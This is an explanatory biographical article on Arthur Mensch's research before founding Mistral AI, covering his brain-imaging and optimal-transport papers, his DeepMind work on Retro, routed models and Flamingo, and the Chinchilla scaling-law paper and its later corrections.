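# Arthur Mensch before Mistral AI: research career, DeepMind and the Chinchilla paper

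## What did Arthur Mensch study and research before DeepMind?

Arthur Mensch is a French machine-learning researcher and the chief executive of Mistral AI, a Paris company that develops language models. He founded it in 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix. Before that he worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, where he helped lead the 2022 Chinchilla paper on how large a language model should be for a given amount of training compute. His research before DeepMind dealt mostly with brain scans and the mathematics of optimisation.

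The dates below come mainly from a short biography by Slush, a start-up conference in Helsinki, and from École Polytechnique's *Arthur Mensch, CEO of Mistral, acting as a big brother* (2026), an account of a talk he gave to students there.

- 2011: Mensch belongs to that year's class at École Polytechnique, the engineering school near Paris. So does Lample. Lacroix studied at the École Normale Supérieure (ENS).
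- 2015: he completes his Polytechnique degree and a master's, "Mathematics, Vision, Learning", at what is now ENS Paris-Saclay. He is also a graduate of Télécom Paris.
- 2015 to 2018: doctorate on machine learning for brain imaging, in the Parietal team at Inria, France's national institute for computer science.
- 2018 to 2020: postdoctoral researcher in applied mathematics at the ENS in Paris.
- 2020: he joins DeepMind's Paris office to work on language models.

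A model is a program with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets the parameters by running the program on examples and correcting them a little each time. The number of parameters, N, measures the model's size. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and D is the number of tokens it is trained on. The loss measures how badly the model predicts its data, so a lower loss is better.

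Training compute, C, is the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) used to train a model. For a standard language model with N parameters trained on D tokens, C is roughly 6 × N × D. For each token, each parameter takes about one multiplication and one addition to make the prediction, and about twice as many operations to work out the corrections. Inference, which means running the finished model to produce output, requires only the prediction, so it takes roughly 2 × N FLOPs per token. A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs to train and about 2 billion FLOPs per token to run.

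### Brain maps from two terabytes of scans

Bertrand Thirion, who led the Parietal team, supervised Mensch's doctorate with Gaël Varoquaux and Julien Mairal, and all three co-wrote its main papers. The data came from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Each recording is a series of three-dimensional images made up of small cubes called voxels, with one number per voxel. The values of neighbouring voxels tend to rise and fall together, and successive images look alike, so the data are large but repetitive. The largest dataset Mensch used, from the Human Connectome Project, has 2,000 recordings of 1,200 images each. At about 200,000 voxels per image, that makes about 480 billion numbers, or 2 terabytes.

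Dictionary learning, also called sparse matrix factorisation, reduces such data to a form a neuroscientist can inspect. It assumes that every image is roughly a weighted sum of a few dozen maps, each showing regions that activate together. The maps form the dictionary, and the weights for one image are its code. If the images are the columns of a table X, the method seeks tables W and A such that X ≈ W × A, where W has one column per map and A has one column of weights per image. For 70 maps, W holds 14 million numbers and A holds 168 million.

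To find them, one minimises, summed over all images x with codes a,

½ ‖x − Wa‖² + λ ‖a‖².

The first term is the error in rebuilding the image. The second discourages large weights, and λ sets how strongly. In each map, the absolute values of the entries must add up to at most 1. This constraint pushes most voxels to exactly zero and leaves a few compact regions.

The obvious procedure is to hold the dictionary fixed and solve for all the codes, then hold the codes fixed and solve for the dictionary, and so on. That can mean going through X hundreds of times. Mairal, Bach and colleagues (2009), in *Online Learning for Matrix Factorization and Sparse Coding*, had already replaced it with an online algorithm, which handles one image (in practice a small batch) at a time:

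1. Take an image x at random.
2. Compute its code a, meaning the 70 weights that best rebuild x from the current dictionary. This is a small regression.
3. Update two running averages, one of a·aᵀ (a 70 × 70 table) and one of x·aᵀ (200,000 × 70). Together they summarise all past images, which the algorithm can then discard.
4. Update the dictionary. Go through the maps one by one, shift each in the direction that lowers the average error on the images so far, and pull it back inside the constraint if it has left it.

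This method works well with a huge number of images, but less well when each image is very large, because the work in each step grows in proportion to the number of voxels.

In *Dictionary Learning for Massive Matrix Factorization* (2016), Mensch, Mairal and colleagues kept the four steps but read only a random subset of each image's voxels. If the subset is a tenth, a step reads 20,000 voxels from disk instead of 200,000. The code now comes from a regression on those 20,000 alone. That is still plenty of measurements for 70 unknowns, and the voxels are so redundant that the result is close to that of the full regression. Each step updates the running average of x·aᵀ only in the rows for those voxels, and changes the dictionary's maps only at those voxels. The amount of computation per step therefore depends on the size of the subset. The next batch uses a different subset, so the algorithm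 eventually covers every voxel.

One simpler way to save time was to shrink all the images beforehand with a random projection, but the resulting maps would describe the shrunken data and couldn't be read as brain regions. Another was to discard most of the images. Mensch and his co-authors compared this second approach with their own method at about the same running time. Their method read a ninth of the voxels in half of the images, while the alternative read a twentieth of the images in full. Judged by eye, their method's maps were cleaner and closer to those from a full run.

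When it read only a twelfth of the voxels (a reduction factor of 12), the algorithm converged in 3 hours with a strong penalty λ and 10 hours with a weak one, compared with about 30 and 100 hours for the original. Up to a reduction factor of 8, the error on unseen images and the sparsity of the maps were comparable to the original's. At a factor of 12 with the strong penalty, the maps were somewhat sparser (by 5% on the ratio used to measure sparsity) because of a shortcut in how the algorithm enforces the constraint, but Mensch and colleagues judged them just as interpretable.

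They also tried the method on film ratings, where most of the table is empty and the task is to fill it in. On 140 million Netflix ratings, it took 256 seconds, compared with 1,714 for a fast competing method, and its predictions were slightly better. On a set of 1 million ratings, it was slower, taking 8 seconds compared with 6.

The 2016 algorithm had no proof of convergence. A code computed from a random tenth of an image is slightly off, and the error does not shrink as the run goes on, so the dictionary may end up oscillating around a solution. *Stochastic Subsampling for Factorizing Huge Matrices* (Mensch, Mairal and colleagues, 2017), which appeared in an IEEE journal in 2018, addressed this by averaging. When an image comes round again with a new subset of voxels, the algorithm combines the new estimates with those from earlier visits, and over many visits the average approaches what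 the full image would have given. Mensch and colleagues proved that the modified algorithm converges, with probability one, to a stationary point, where no small change to the dictionary improves the fit. This may not be the best possible dictionary, since the problem is not convex. The proof gives no rate of convergence, so the evidence for the algorithm's speed comes from experiments. The table shows the time Mensch and colleagues needed to get within 1% of the final error on unseen data.

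| Data | Size | Full reading | Random subsets | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Connectome Project scans | 2 TB | 3 h 50 min | 17 min | 13.3× |
| ADHD-200 brain scans | 2 GB | 6 min | 28 s | 11.8× |
| Hyperspectral images, dictionary learning | 103 GB | 1 h 16 min | 11 min | 6.8× |
| Hyperspectral images, non-negative version | 103 GB | 2 h 30 min | 43 min | 3.4× |

The hours can't be compared directly with those of 2016 because the settings changed, including the batch size, which was 200 brain images instead of 40. The speed-up ratio is similar, but it applies to getting within 1%. To get within 0.01% on the Human Connectome data, the speed-up drops to 3.4×. The method is faster because it approximates, so it suits someone who wants usable brain maps better than someone who wants high numerical precision.

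### Pooling small brain studies

Mensch then used the maps for decoding, which means predicting from a brain image what a person was doing when it was recorded. In a typical fMRI study, volunteers look at faces or do sums in the scanner, and researchers try to predict which of these conditions produced each image. A plain classifier needs a weight for every voxel and every condition, about 4 million for the 23 conditions in the Human Connectome tasks, while most studies yield data from fewer than a hundred people. Merging studies would provide more data, but each study has its own tasks and labels.

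In *Learning Neural Representations of Human Cognition across Many fMRI Studies*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2017, Mensch, Mairal and colleagues trained one model on several studies at once, using five in all. The model has three layers. The first projects an image onto brain networks that dictionary learning had found in scans of people at rest, at three levels of detail (16, 64 and 512 maps). The subsampling algorithm computed these maps from 4 terabytes of recordings in 5 hours. The second layer compresses the result to 100 numbers, using the same weights for every study. The third has a separate classifier for each study, with that study's own labels. The studies don't need a common list of mental processes, because the 100 numbers can capture what they share. At each training step, the team also set a random three quarters of those numbers to zero, a technique called dropout,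 so that the model could not rely on only a few of them.

They tested on people whose scans were not used in training. Across four target studies, accuracy was 1.3 to 13.4 percentage points higher than with a plain classifier. Where the gain was large, nearly all of it came from the compression and the dropout. Sharing between studies added only 1.1 to 1.6 points on three of the four. On the fourth, LA5c, whose tasks had little in common with the rest, it lowered accuracy from 62.6% with LA5c alone to 59.8% with all the studies.

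Sharing helped when data were scarce, and studies with ten or so subjects were still very common in the field. With just five people to train on, sharing added 13 points on one study, 8 on another and 6 on a third. A follow-up, *Extracting Universal Representations of Cognition across Brain-Imaging Studies* (2018), covered 35 studies and improved decoding for 80% of them.

Speaking at his old school in January 2026, Mensch recommended a doctorate, telling students that a thesis teaches one to persevere and see projects through. He thought this was good preparation for running a company, which he described as "90% struggle and 10% success", according to École Polytechnique.

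### Postdoctoral mathematics

At the ENS, Mensch worked with the mathematician Gabriel Peyré on optimal transport, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. If one distribution is a heap of sand and the other is the shape it has to take, the distance is the least total work needed to move the sand, where the work for each unit depends on where it starts and ends. This distance remains meaningful even when the two distributions do not overlap, which makes it useful as a loss for training generative models.

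Exact calculation takes on the order of n³ operations for n samples. The usual remedy is to add a penalty to the cost, ε times a measure of how far the plan departs from pairing points at random. Sinkhorn's algorithm, from the 1960s, solves this smoother problem by going back and forth between two functions, f for the first distribution and g for the second, which act a little like prices for collecting and delivering sand. With ε set to 1, the update for f is

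f(x) = −log of the average, over points y of the second distribution, of exp(g(y) − c(x, y)),

and the update for g mirrors it. In practice one draws the samples once, fills in a table of all the pairwise costs, and iterates. But this yields the distance between two particular samples, when what one wants is the distance between the distributions behind them. If fresh data keep arriving, a common fix is to run Sinkhorn on many small batches and average the results. Each batch gives a biased answer, though, and averaging does not remove the bias.

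Mensch and Peyré (2020), in *Online Sinkhorn*, let a single estimate build up over the whole stream. Each step draws a new batch, computes the update from it, and blends it with what is already there:

new exp(−f) = (1 − η) × old exp(−f) + η × the batch's estimate,

with a step size η between 0 and 1 that typically shrinks over time. In the computer's memory, exp(−f) is a weighted sum of bumps, one for each sample so far. A step adds new bumps and scales down the old ones.

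They proved that with batches of a fixed size n, the estimate gets within order 1/√n of the right functions but may get no closer. If the batches grow, even very slowly, it converges to them. However, memory grows with the number of samples and computing time with its square. The error bound also grows exponentially as ε shrinks, so it is uninformative for transport with almost no penalty. The practical gains varied a lot. As a warm-up for ordinary Sinkhorn, at the smallest ε tested, the method was 17 times faster on a two-dimensional problem and 5.3 times faster on a three-dimensional scan of a figurine. In ten dimensions, which is still few by the standards of machine learning, it was 1.4 times faster.

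*Geometric Losses for Distributional Learning* (Mensch, Blondel and Peyré, 2019) uses regularised optimal transport to define a loss for models that output a probability distribution. The loss penalises predictions near the target less than distant ones.

Mensch also worked on game theory with Joan Bruna of New York University. *A mean-field analysis of two-player zero-sum games* (Domingo-Enrich, Jelassi and colleagues, 2020), which both men co-wrote, studies how to find equilibria in which each player's strategy is a probability distribution. At an equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. A related paper, *Extragradient with player sampling for faster Nash equilibrium finding* (2019), reuses the trick from the brain scans. The standard method computes 2n gradients for every update in a game with n players, while the faster version updates only a random subset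 of players at each step.

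## What did he work on at DeepMind, and why did he leave?

Mensch says he stayed at DeepMind for two and a half years. He resigned in spring 2023, so he probably joined the Paris office in autumn 2020. In *Creating a European AI unicorn*, a McKinsey interview from May 2024, he credited "typical research serendipity" for his move from optimal transport to language models. At DeepMind he found a small team working on deep learning, which revived his earlier interest in it.

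Apart from the Chinchilla paper, three of Mensch's papers at DeepMind stand out. Two of them, on Retro and on routed models, are about ways to improve a language model without much more computation per token. The third is about Flamingo, a language model that also takes images and video as input. Mensch also co-authored, with many others, the 2021 paper on Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model.

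### Retro: looking text up instead of memorising it

Extra parameters help a model in two ways: it does more computation on each token, and it can memorise more of its training text. Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021), in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, tried to separate the two. Their model, Retro, searches a database while it predicts, so it has less need to store text in its parameters. It works like this:

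1. Cut the database into chunks of 64 tokens. Run each chunk through BERT, an older language model, to get a list of numbers that reflects its content. Store these numbers with the chunk and with the 64 tokens that followed it in the original document.
2. Cut the text that Retro is processing into chunks of 64 tokens too. When a chunk is complete, compute its BERT numbers and find the database chunks with the closest numbers.
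3. Pass these neighbours and their continuations through a small two-layer network, the encoder.
4. Predict the next chunk using both the text so far and the encoder's output. The link between them is cross-attention, an operation that scores each piece of the retrieved text for relevance and takes a weighted average.

The continuations help because the text that followed a similar passage is often a good hint about what comes next. During training, the team excluded neighbours from the same document because they might have contained the text the model had to predict.

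BERT is frozen, meaning its parameters don't change during training, so the team could find all the neighbours for the training text in advance. Working with chunks also keeps the index manageable. An earlier method, kNN-LM, stores 1,024 numbers for every token, which takes 15 terabytes for Wikipedia. Retro needs 215 gigabytes for Wikipedia and 93 terabytes for its full database of about 1.75 trillion tokens, which it can search in 10 milliseconds.

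The largest Retro model had 7.5 billion parameters. It beat both Gopher and the 178-billion-parameter Jurassic-1 on most of the test sets in the Pile, a collection of texts from many sources. At two FLOPs per parameter for each token, Retro uses about 15 billion operations per token and Jurassic-1 about 356 billion, not counting Retro's search and encoder. Retro's advantage over similarly sized models without retrieval did not shrink between 150 million and 7 billion parameters.

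Retrieval didn't help on mathematics problems or Ubuntu chat logs, where Retro was no better than a plain 7-billion-parameter model, perhaps because the search turned up nothing relevant. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, Retro got 45.5% right, compared with 30.4% for the plain model and 51.4% for FiD, a competing retrieval system.

A more serious worry is that the test text may be in the database. On Wikitext103, a set of Wikipedia articles, Borgeaud and colleagues measured a perplexity (a form of the loss, so lower is better) of 22.96 for a plain model, 18.97 for Retro with Wikipedia as its database, and 3.92 with the full database. They attribute part of the last drop to overlapping text their filter missed. When they scored only the chunks that shared fewer than eight consecutive tokens with the nearest training text, Retro still did better, so it does more than copy,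 though copying inflates some of its most striking figures.

The team also converted existing models into Retro models. They froze a finished 7-billion-parameter model and trained only the new parts, less than 10% of the weights, on 3% as much text as the original training used. The converted model was nearly as good as a Retro model trained from scratch.

### Routed models: more parameters at the same cost per token

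A mixture of experts, also called a routed model, is another way to add parameters with almost no extra computation. It keeps several versions of some of its layers, called experts, and a small component called the router picks one for each token. A layer with 64 experts has 64 times as many parameters as an ordinary one, but each token still passes through only one expert. The whole model still has to fit in memory, though.

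Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, measured how much this helps. They trained 168 models in six sizes, with up to 512 experts, and compared three kinds of router:

- **S-BASE** scores every expert for each token, then uses Sinkhorn's algorithm to spread the tokens evenly over the experts while keeping the scores high. Mensch had worked on this algorithm as a postdoc, although the paper does not record whose idea it was to use it here.
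- **RL-R** learns by trial and error. Its reward is the probability that the model gave to the correct next token.
- **HASH** learns nothing. It divides the token's number in the vocabulary by the number of experts and uses the remainder to pick one.

Routing lowered the loss at every size, and S-BASE did best overall. To describe the results, the team fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss L. Here N counts only the parameters that a single token uses, and E is the number of experts:

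log L = a log N + b log E + c log N log E + d.

The final version also lets the effect of E level off at both ends of the range. The effect of extra experts depends on b + c log N. For all three routers, b is negative and c is positive, so this sum gets closer to zero as N grows, and the gain from extra experts shrinks. If c were zero, doubling the number of experts would cut the loss by the same percentage in a small model as in a large one.

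With the coefficients for S-BASE, a model with N = 1 billion and 64 experts should perform like a plain model about three times its size. At N = 100 billion, the factor would be only about 1.5. Clark and colleagues calculated that the benefit would disappear at N = 937 billion for S-BASE and at about 85 billion for the other two methods. These are long extrapolations, since the largest model in the study had about 200 billion parameters in total and used only a small part of them for each token.

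The team trained every model on 130 billion tokens, whatever its size. They warned that their figures held only for that amount of data, and they expected the cutoff to rise with more data. They recommended routing for any model up to N = 1.3 billion, with 64 or 128 experts and one expert per token. A month later, the Chinchilla paper addressed how much data a model of a given size should get.

### Flamingo: joining a vision model to a language model

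In *Flamingo* (2022), Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues built a model that takes text mixed with images or video and produces text. They wanted it to pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, without further training, as large language models can. They took vision and language models that had already been trained, froze both, and trained only the connections between them. The language model was Chinchilla, in versions with 1.4, 7 and 70 billion parameters. The largest Flamingo model had 80 billion.

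The vision model turns a picture into a grid of features, and a video into a longer series of them. A component called the Perceiver Resampler condenses any number of these features to 64 visual tokens. New cross-attention layers between Chinchilla's own layers then bring the visual information into the text prediction. Retro converted existing models in a similar way, but with retrieved passages instead of pictures.

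Inserting untrained layers into a working model would normally ruin its output. To avoid this, the team multiplied the output of each new layer by tanh(α), where α is a trainable number that starts at zero. Since tanh(0) = 0, the new layers have no effect at first, and the model behaves exactly like Chinchilla. As training moves α away from zero, the images gradually begin to affect the model's output.

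Each text token has direct access only to the most recent image. Information about earlier images reaches it through Chinchilla's own layers. This restriction worked better than giving each token direct access to all the images. It also let the model handle prompts with 32 examples, even though its training on web pages used at most five images at once. The training data came from 43 million web pages, about 2.1 billion captioned images and 27 million short videos.

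With 32 examples in the prompt, Flamingo beat the best specially trained systems on 6 of 16 benchmarks. On iVQA, a test of questions about videos, it scored 45.3, compared with 35.4 for a system trained on 6,000 examples. It usually lost where special training data were plentiful. On VQAv2, a test of questions about images, it scored 67.6, compared with 80.2 for a system trained on 444,000 examples. Alayrac and colleagues used five of the 16 benchmarks, including VQAv2 but not iVQA, to make design decisions, so the scores on those five may be a little too high.

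### How large was his part?

Mistral's 2023 fundraising memo calls Mensch "lead author" of Chinchilla, Retro and Flamingo. The author lists support this for Chinchilla, where he was one of four lead authors, and probably for Retro, but not for Flamingo.

| Work | Mensch's place in the author list | Lead author? |
|---|---|---|
| Retro (December 2021) | Second of 28 names, with the same mark as Borgeaud, Hoffmann and Sifre | Probably, as one of four |
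| Routed models (February 2022) | One of four with "shared first authorship" | Yes, shared |
| Chinchilla (March 2022) | One of four equal lead contributors | Yes, shared |
| Flamingo (April 2022) | One of eight equal contributors in the second group, after the lead group | No |
| Gemini (December 2023) | One of several hundred core contributors | No |

The memo's list leaves out the routed-models study, where his claim to be a lead author is stronger than for Flamingo.

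Some profiles also credit him with work on Gemini, Google's family of models that handle text, images, audio and video. Google released it about eight months after he resigned, but the technical report, *Gemini* (2023), lists him as a core contributor, defined as someone who had "significant impact throughout the project". He can't have met that definition literally, since he was gone for the last months, and the list doesn't specify what he did. Flamingo, an earlier DeepMind model for text and images, is a possible link, but Google built Gemini differently, training one model on all four kinds of data together.

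### Teams of five

In 20VC's podcast episode *Mistral's Arthur Mensch* (2024), Mensch said the main lesson he took from DeepMind was that a team of five is faster than a team of 50, unless the 50 work as ten teams of five that are "sufficiently uncoupled". He said he had learned this "the hard way".

According to the 20VC transcript, Mensch thinks the teams can't be completely separate and should share infrastructure, code and findings. But he sees teaching a model more languages, making it better at code or mathematics, and adding images as only loosely connected jobs, and thinks the people doing them shouldn't spend their days in coordination meetings. He said DeepMind's approach had worked very well at first but Gemini was "a bit too slow", though he thought the laboratory had since recovered.

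In *Discussion w Arthur Mensch, CEO of Mistral AI*, Mensch told the investor Elad Gil that AI teams that invent things have always had four or five people. At Mistral he set up squads of five, with some working on data and others on pretraining, the main phase of training a model.

His own publications only partly fit this. Retro, Chinchilla and the routed-models paper each had a core of four, but each also had more than a dozen other authors, and the experiments depended on computing infrastructure that a team of five could hardly have built alone. That is consistent with his advice to share infrastructure, but "four or five people" leaves out many of those who did the work. Mistral had only 25 people when he spoke to 20VC, and he acknowledged that keeping teams independent would get harder as the company grew.

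### Leaving DeepMind

Mensch has said he left mainly because he saw an opportunity. He, Lample and Lacroix had known each other since they were students, and they had long thought about starting a company. He told Gil that they "were waiting for the hour", and that it came "with GPT to some extent", presumably meaning ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released in November 2022. They saw that they could hire a good team from day one and move fast, since others had already shown how to do it. He told 20VC that the slowness he had seen at DeepMind was one reason he thought a small, capable team had a chance.

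He described being "10%" inclined to leave DeepMind, then more, until he crossed a threshold around the end of March 2023. He made up his mind on a Friday and resigned the following Monday, because he thought it unfair to his colleagues to stay once he had decided.

Sources disagree about when Mistral began. 20VC gives May 2023, while others give April or February. Mensch says he was still at DeepMind in February, so that date can only refer to the founders' preparations. April or May fits better with the start of full-time work.

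## What did the Chinchilla paper find, and has it held up?

A laboratory usually knows how much compute it will have before it trains a large language model, because it knows how many chips it has and for how long. Training compute is given by C ≈ 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so with fixed compute, a larger model must be trained on less text. In the Chinchilla paper, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which Mensch helped lead, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues asked which combination of model size and amount of training text gives the lowest loss.

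Before Chinchilla, developers mostly followed OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which recommended putting most of any extra compute into model size. With ten times the compute, a model should be 5.5 times larger but trained on only 1.8 times as much data. GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), Jurassic-1 (178 billion) and Gopher (280 billion) were each trained on about 300 billion tokens. Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion parameters, was trained on 270 billion, or about half a token per parameter.

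Hoffmann and colleagues had two objections to the work by Kaplan's team. The first was about the learning rate, which sets how large a correction the model gets at each training step. Developers usually lower it gradually, and the final loss is lowest if the decline ends about when training does. Kaplan's team used the same schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for every model, and estimated the results of shorter training from losses partway through, when the rate was still high. A schedule planned for the shorter length would have given a lower loss, so their method made shorter training look worse than it was. The second objection was that many of Kaplan's models had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of those in the new study had over 500 million. The trend bends slightly as models grow, so very small models can be a poor guide to larger ones. Later tests, described below,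 showed that the schedule mattered much less than Hoffmann and his co-authors thought.

### Three methods

The team trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and used three methods to estimate the best split of compute between model size and training data.

For the envelope method, the team trained each size of model four times, with the longest schedule 16 times the length of the shortest, and plotted the loss throughout each run against the compute used so far. At each of 1,500 amounts of compute, they found the curve with the lowest loss and noted its model size (N) and token count (D). They then fitted the power laws N ∝ Cᵃ and D ∝ Cᵇ, where C is compute. If a is 0.5, the best model size and the best amount of data both grow with the square root of the compute.

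For the fixed-budget method, the team chose nine compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs. At each budget they trained models of many sizes, giving each one just enough tokens to use up the budget. Final loss plotted against model size formed a U-shaped curve, because it was higher for models too small to make good use of their data and for models too large for the data they got. The team fitted a parabola to each curve to find the size with the lowest loss, then fitted a power law to the nine results.

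The formula method fits one equation to the final losses of all the runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from limited parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited data and training steps. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. For Gopher, they give about 0.05 for the size term and 0.25 for the data term, so most of the avoidable loss came from too little data. For a model with a quarter of the parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the terms are about 0.08 and 0.16, so the total loss is lower.

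To find the best split, replace D with C/(6N) and set the derivative with respect to N to zero. This gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β,

which means that at the optimum, 1% more parameters would lower the loss by as much as 1% more data. Solving for N gives a = β/(α + β), and b = α/(α + β). When α and β are equal, both exponents are one half.

| Method | Exponent for size (a) | Exponent for data (b) | With ten times the compute |
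|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.2× size, 3.2× data |
| Fixed budgets | 0.49 | 0.51 | 3.1× size, 3.2× data |
| Formula | 0.46 | 0.54 | 2.9× size, 3.5× data |
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.27 | 5.5× size, 1.8× data |

The fixed-budget method gave similar exponents on two other datasets, 0.50 for web text and 0.53 for computer code. The team also tested the two recommendations at 10²¹ FLOPs, where Kaplan's rule gives 4.68 billion parameters and the envelope method gives 2.86 billion. They trained a model of roughly each size, and the smaller one ended with the lower loss. The gap between the recommendations grows with compute. Extrapolating from those two sizes with each method's exponent to Gopher's budget, which is 576 times larger, gives about 480 billion parameters under Kaplan's rule and 69 billion under the envelope method.

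### Twenty tokens per parameter

If size and data grow at the same rate, the number of tokens per parameter stays constant. The envelope method puts it at slightly over 20:

| Parameters | Best number of tokens | Training compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20.2 billion | 1.21 × 10²⁰ |
| 10 billion | 205 billion | 1.23 × 10²² |
| 67 billion | 1.5 trillion | 5.76 × 10²³ |
| 175 billion | 3.7 trillion | 3.85 × 10²⁴ |
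| 1 trillion | 21.2 trillion | 1.27 × 10²⁶ |

People usually round this to 20, so D = 20N and C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N², which gives N = √(C/120). Gopher's budget was 5.76 × 10²³ FLOPs. Dividing by 120 gives 4.8 × 10²¹, and taking the square root gives a model of about 69 billion parameters. Twenty times that is 1.4 trillion tokens. By the same rule, a model as large as GPT-3 made sense only with nearly seven times Gopher's compute.

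The formula method gave a lower estimate of the best size for Gopher's compute budget, 40 billion parameters, which implies about 60 tokens per parameter. DeepMind trained Chinchilla at the upper end of the range, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

Chinchilla did better than Gopher on almost every test, with a quarter of the parameters and therefore about a quarter of the computation per token to run. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, it got 67.6% right, compared with 60.0% for Gopher and 43.9% for GPT-3. It was ahead of Gopher in 51 subjects, level in two and behind in four, including college mathematics. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a large, varied collection of tests, it averaged 65.1% against Gopher's 54.4% and did worse on only four. Some gains were small, such as on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, where it scored 80.8%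 against 79.2%.

Chinchilla differed from Gopher in more than size and training data. It also used a newer optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its errors), a slightly different tokenizer, and a more precise stored copy of its parameters during training. When Hoffmann and colleagues tested the new optimiser and the more precise copy on a 680-million-parameter model, the new setup clearly beat Gopher's. Some of Chinchilla's lead must come from these improvements, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

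The team acknowledged other limits. They had only two comparable large runs, with nothing in between, and they trained Chinchilla once. Because Chinchilla was trained on over four times as much text as Gopher, its training data may have included more of the test material, so they put less weight on tests of plain text prediction than on MMLU and BIG-bench. They described their scaling runs as using less than one full pass over the data, which leaves open what happens when developers run out of text and have to repeat it. Chinchilla itself went through its small Wikipedia portion 3.4 times. The best model size also seemed to grow a little more slowly at high compute than a power law predicts, so even 70 billion parameters might be too many.

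### A mistake in the formula fit

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tried to repeat the formula method. They did not have the original data, so they reconstructed 245 runs from a chart in the Chinchilla paper, reading each run's size and compute from the position of its dot and its loss from the dot's colour. They left out five runs with extremely little data for their size and fitted the same equation to the rest.

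| | Published | Refitted (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 (0.03) |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 (125) |
| α | 0.34 | 0.348 (0.02) |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085 (1,293) |
| β | 0.28 | 0.366 (0.02) |
| Exponent for size, a | 0.46 | 0.513 (0.02) |
| Best tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 |

The published equation fitted the reconstructed data badly, partly because of rounding. A comment in the paper's source files gives β as 0.2849, and rounding it to 0.28 makes the data term about 13% too large at 100 billion tokens. But the unrounded values also fitted worse than the new ones.

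Hoffmann and colleagues gave an uncertainty range of 0.454 to 0.455 for a. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such a narrow range would require about 600,000 training runs, but Hoffmann's team probably had fewer than 500.

The original authors confirmed the cause. Their fitting program averaged the errors over all the runs when it should have added them up. That made the numbers so small that the program stopped before it had found the best fit. To estimate the uncertainty, they had refitted the equation to many random samples of the runs, but the program again stopped too early, almost where it started. The answers therefore barely differed, which made the estimates look more precise than they were.

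This correction strengthens the paper's main claim. The formula method had disagreed with the other two, but once refitted it agrees with them and with the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla. The individual coefficients are still uncertain, especially B, so a calculation that depends on B alone is unreliable.

### Miscounted parameters

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues found that the parameter counts the Chinchilla paper lists for 50 models all differ from those the standard formula gives for the models' dimensions. The gap averages 7.4% and reaches 15.2%. A variant of the formula that counts five blocks of attention parameters per layer instead of four matches 44 of the 50 listed counts. When they refitted the scaling equation with each of the three sets of counts, the best ratio of training tokens to parameters stayed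 near 20.

They then distorted the counts on purpose to see what it would take to change the result:

- Multiplying every count by the same number moves the ratio up or down, but it stays the same at every level of compute.
- Adding the same number to every count makes the ratio drift with compute. Shifts of up to 40 million parameters in either direction, nearly the size of the smallest model, moved α between 0.20 and 0.48.
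- Stretching or squeezing the range of sizes also makes the ratio drift.
- Random noise makes the estimates less certain and raises the ratio.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the main results withstand sizable errors, which is fair for errors of the size they found in the Chinchilla paper. But they tested only mistakes in the model sizes and used Epoch AI's reconstructed data, so they could not have caught a problem with the training runs themselves.

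### Why Kaplan's answer was different

Kaplan's team excluded the embedding parameters, a table that turns each token into a list of numbers, when they counted a model's parameters. This has much the same effect as subtracting a constant from the count. The table is a negligible share of a large model's parameters, but it can be most of a very small model's.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, removed the embedding parameters from the count in the Chinchilla equation and simulated models in Kaplan's range, from about 800 parameters to 1.6 billion. The exponent for size was 0.74 with the published coefficients and 0.78 with the refitted ones, close to Kaplan's 0.73. They also trained five tiny models and got 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

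Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, started from a close copy of Kaplan's setup and changed one thing at a time, using over 900 training runs on models of up to 901 million parameters. On one of their two datasets, the exponent for size fell like this:

| Change | Exponent for size |
|---|---|
| Close copy of Kaplan's setup | 0.835 |
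| Count the compute of the model's last layer | 0.706 |
| Shorten the warm-up | 0.602 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.571 |
| Tune the optimiser for each size, with no decay | 0.497 |

The last layer scores every token in the vocabulary, and ignoring it underestimates the compute of the smallest models by about 90%. Kaplan's warm-up, the opening stretch of training in which the learning rate rises, lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. For some of the small models, that was longer than the best total training length. These models needed extra data to finish the warm-up, so the best amount of data seemed to grow slowly with compute and the best model size seemed to grow quickly.

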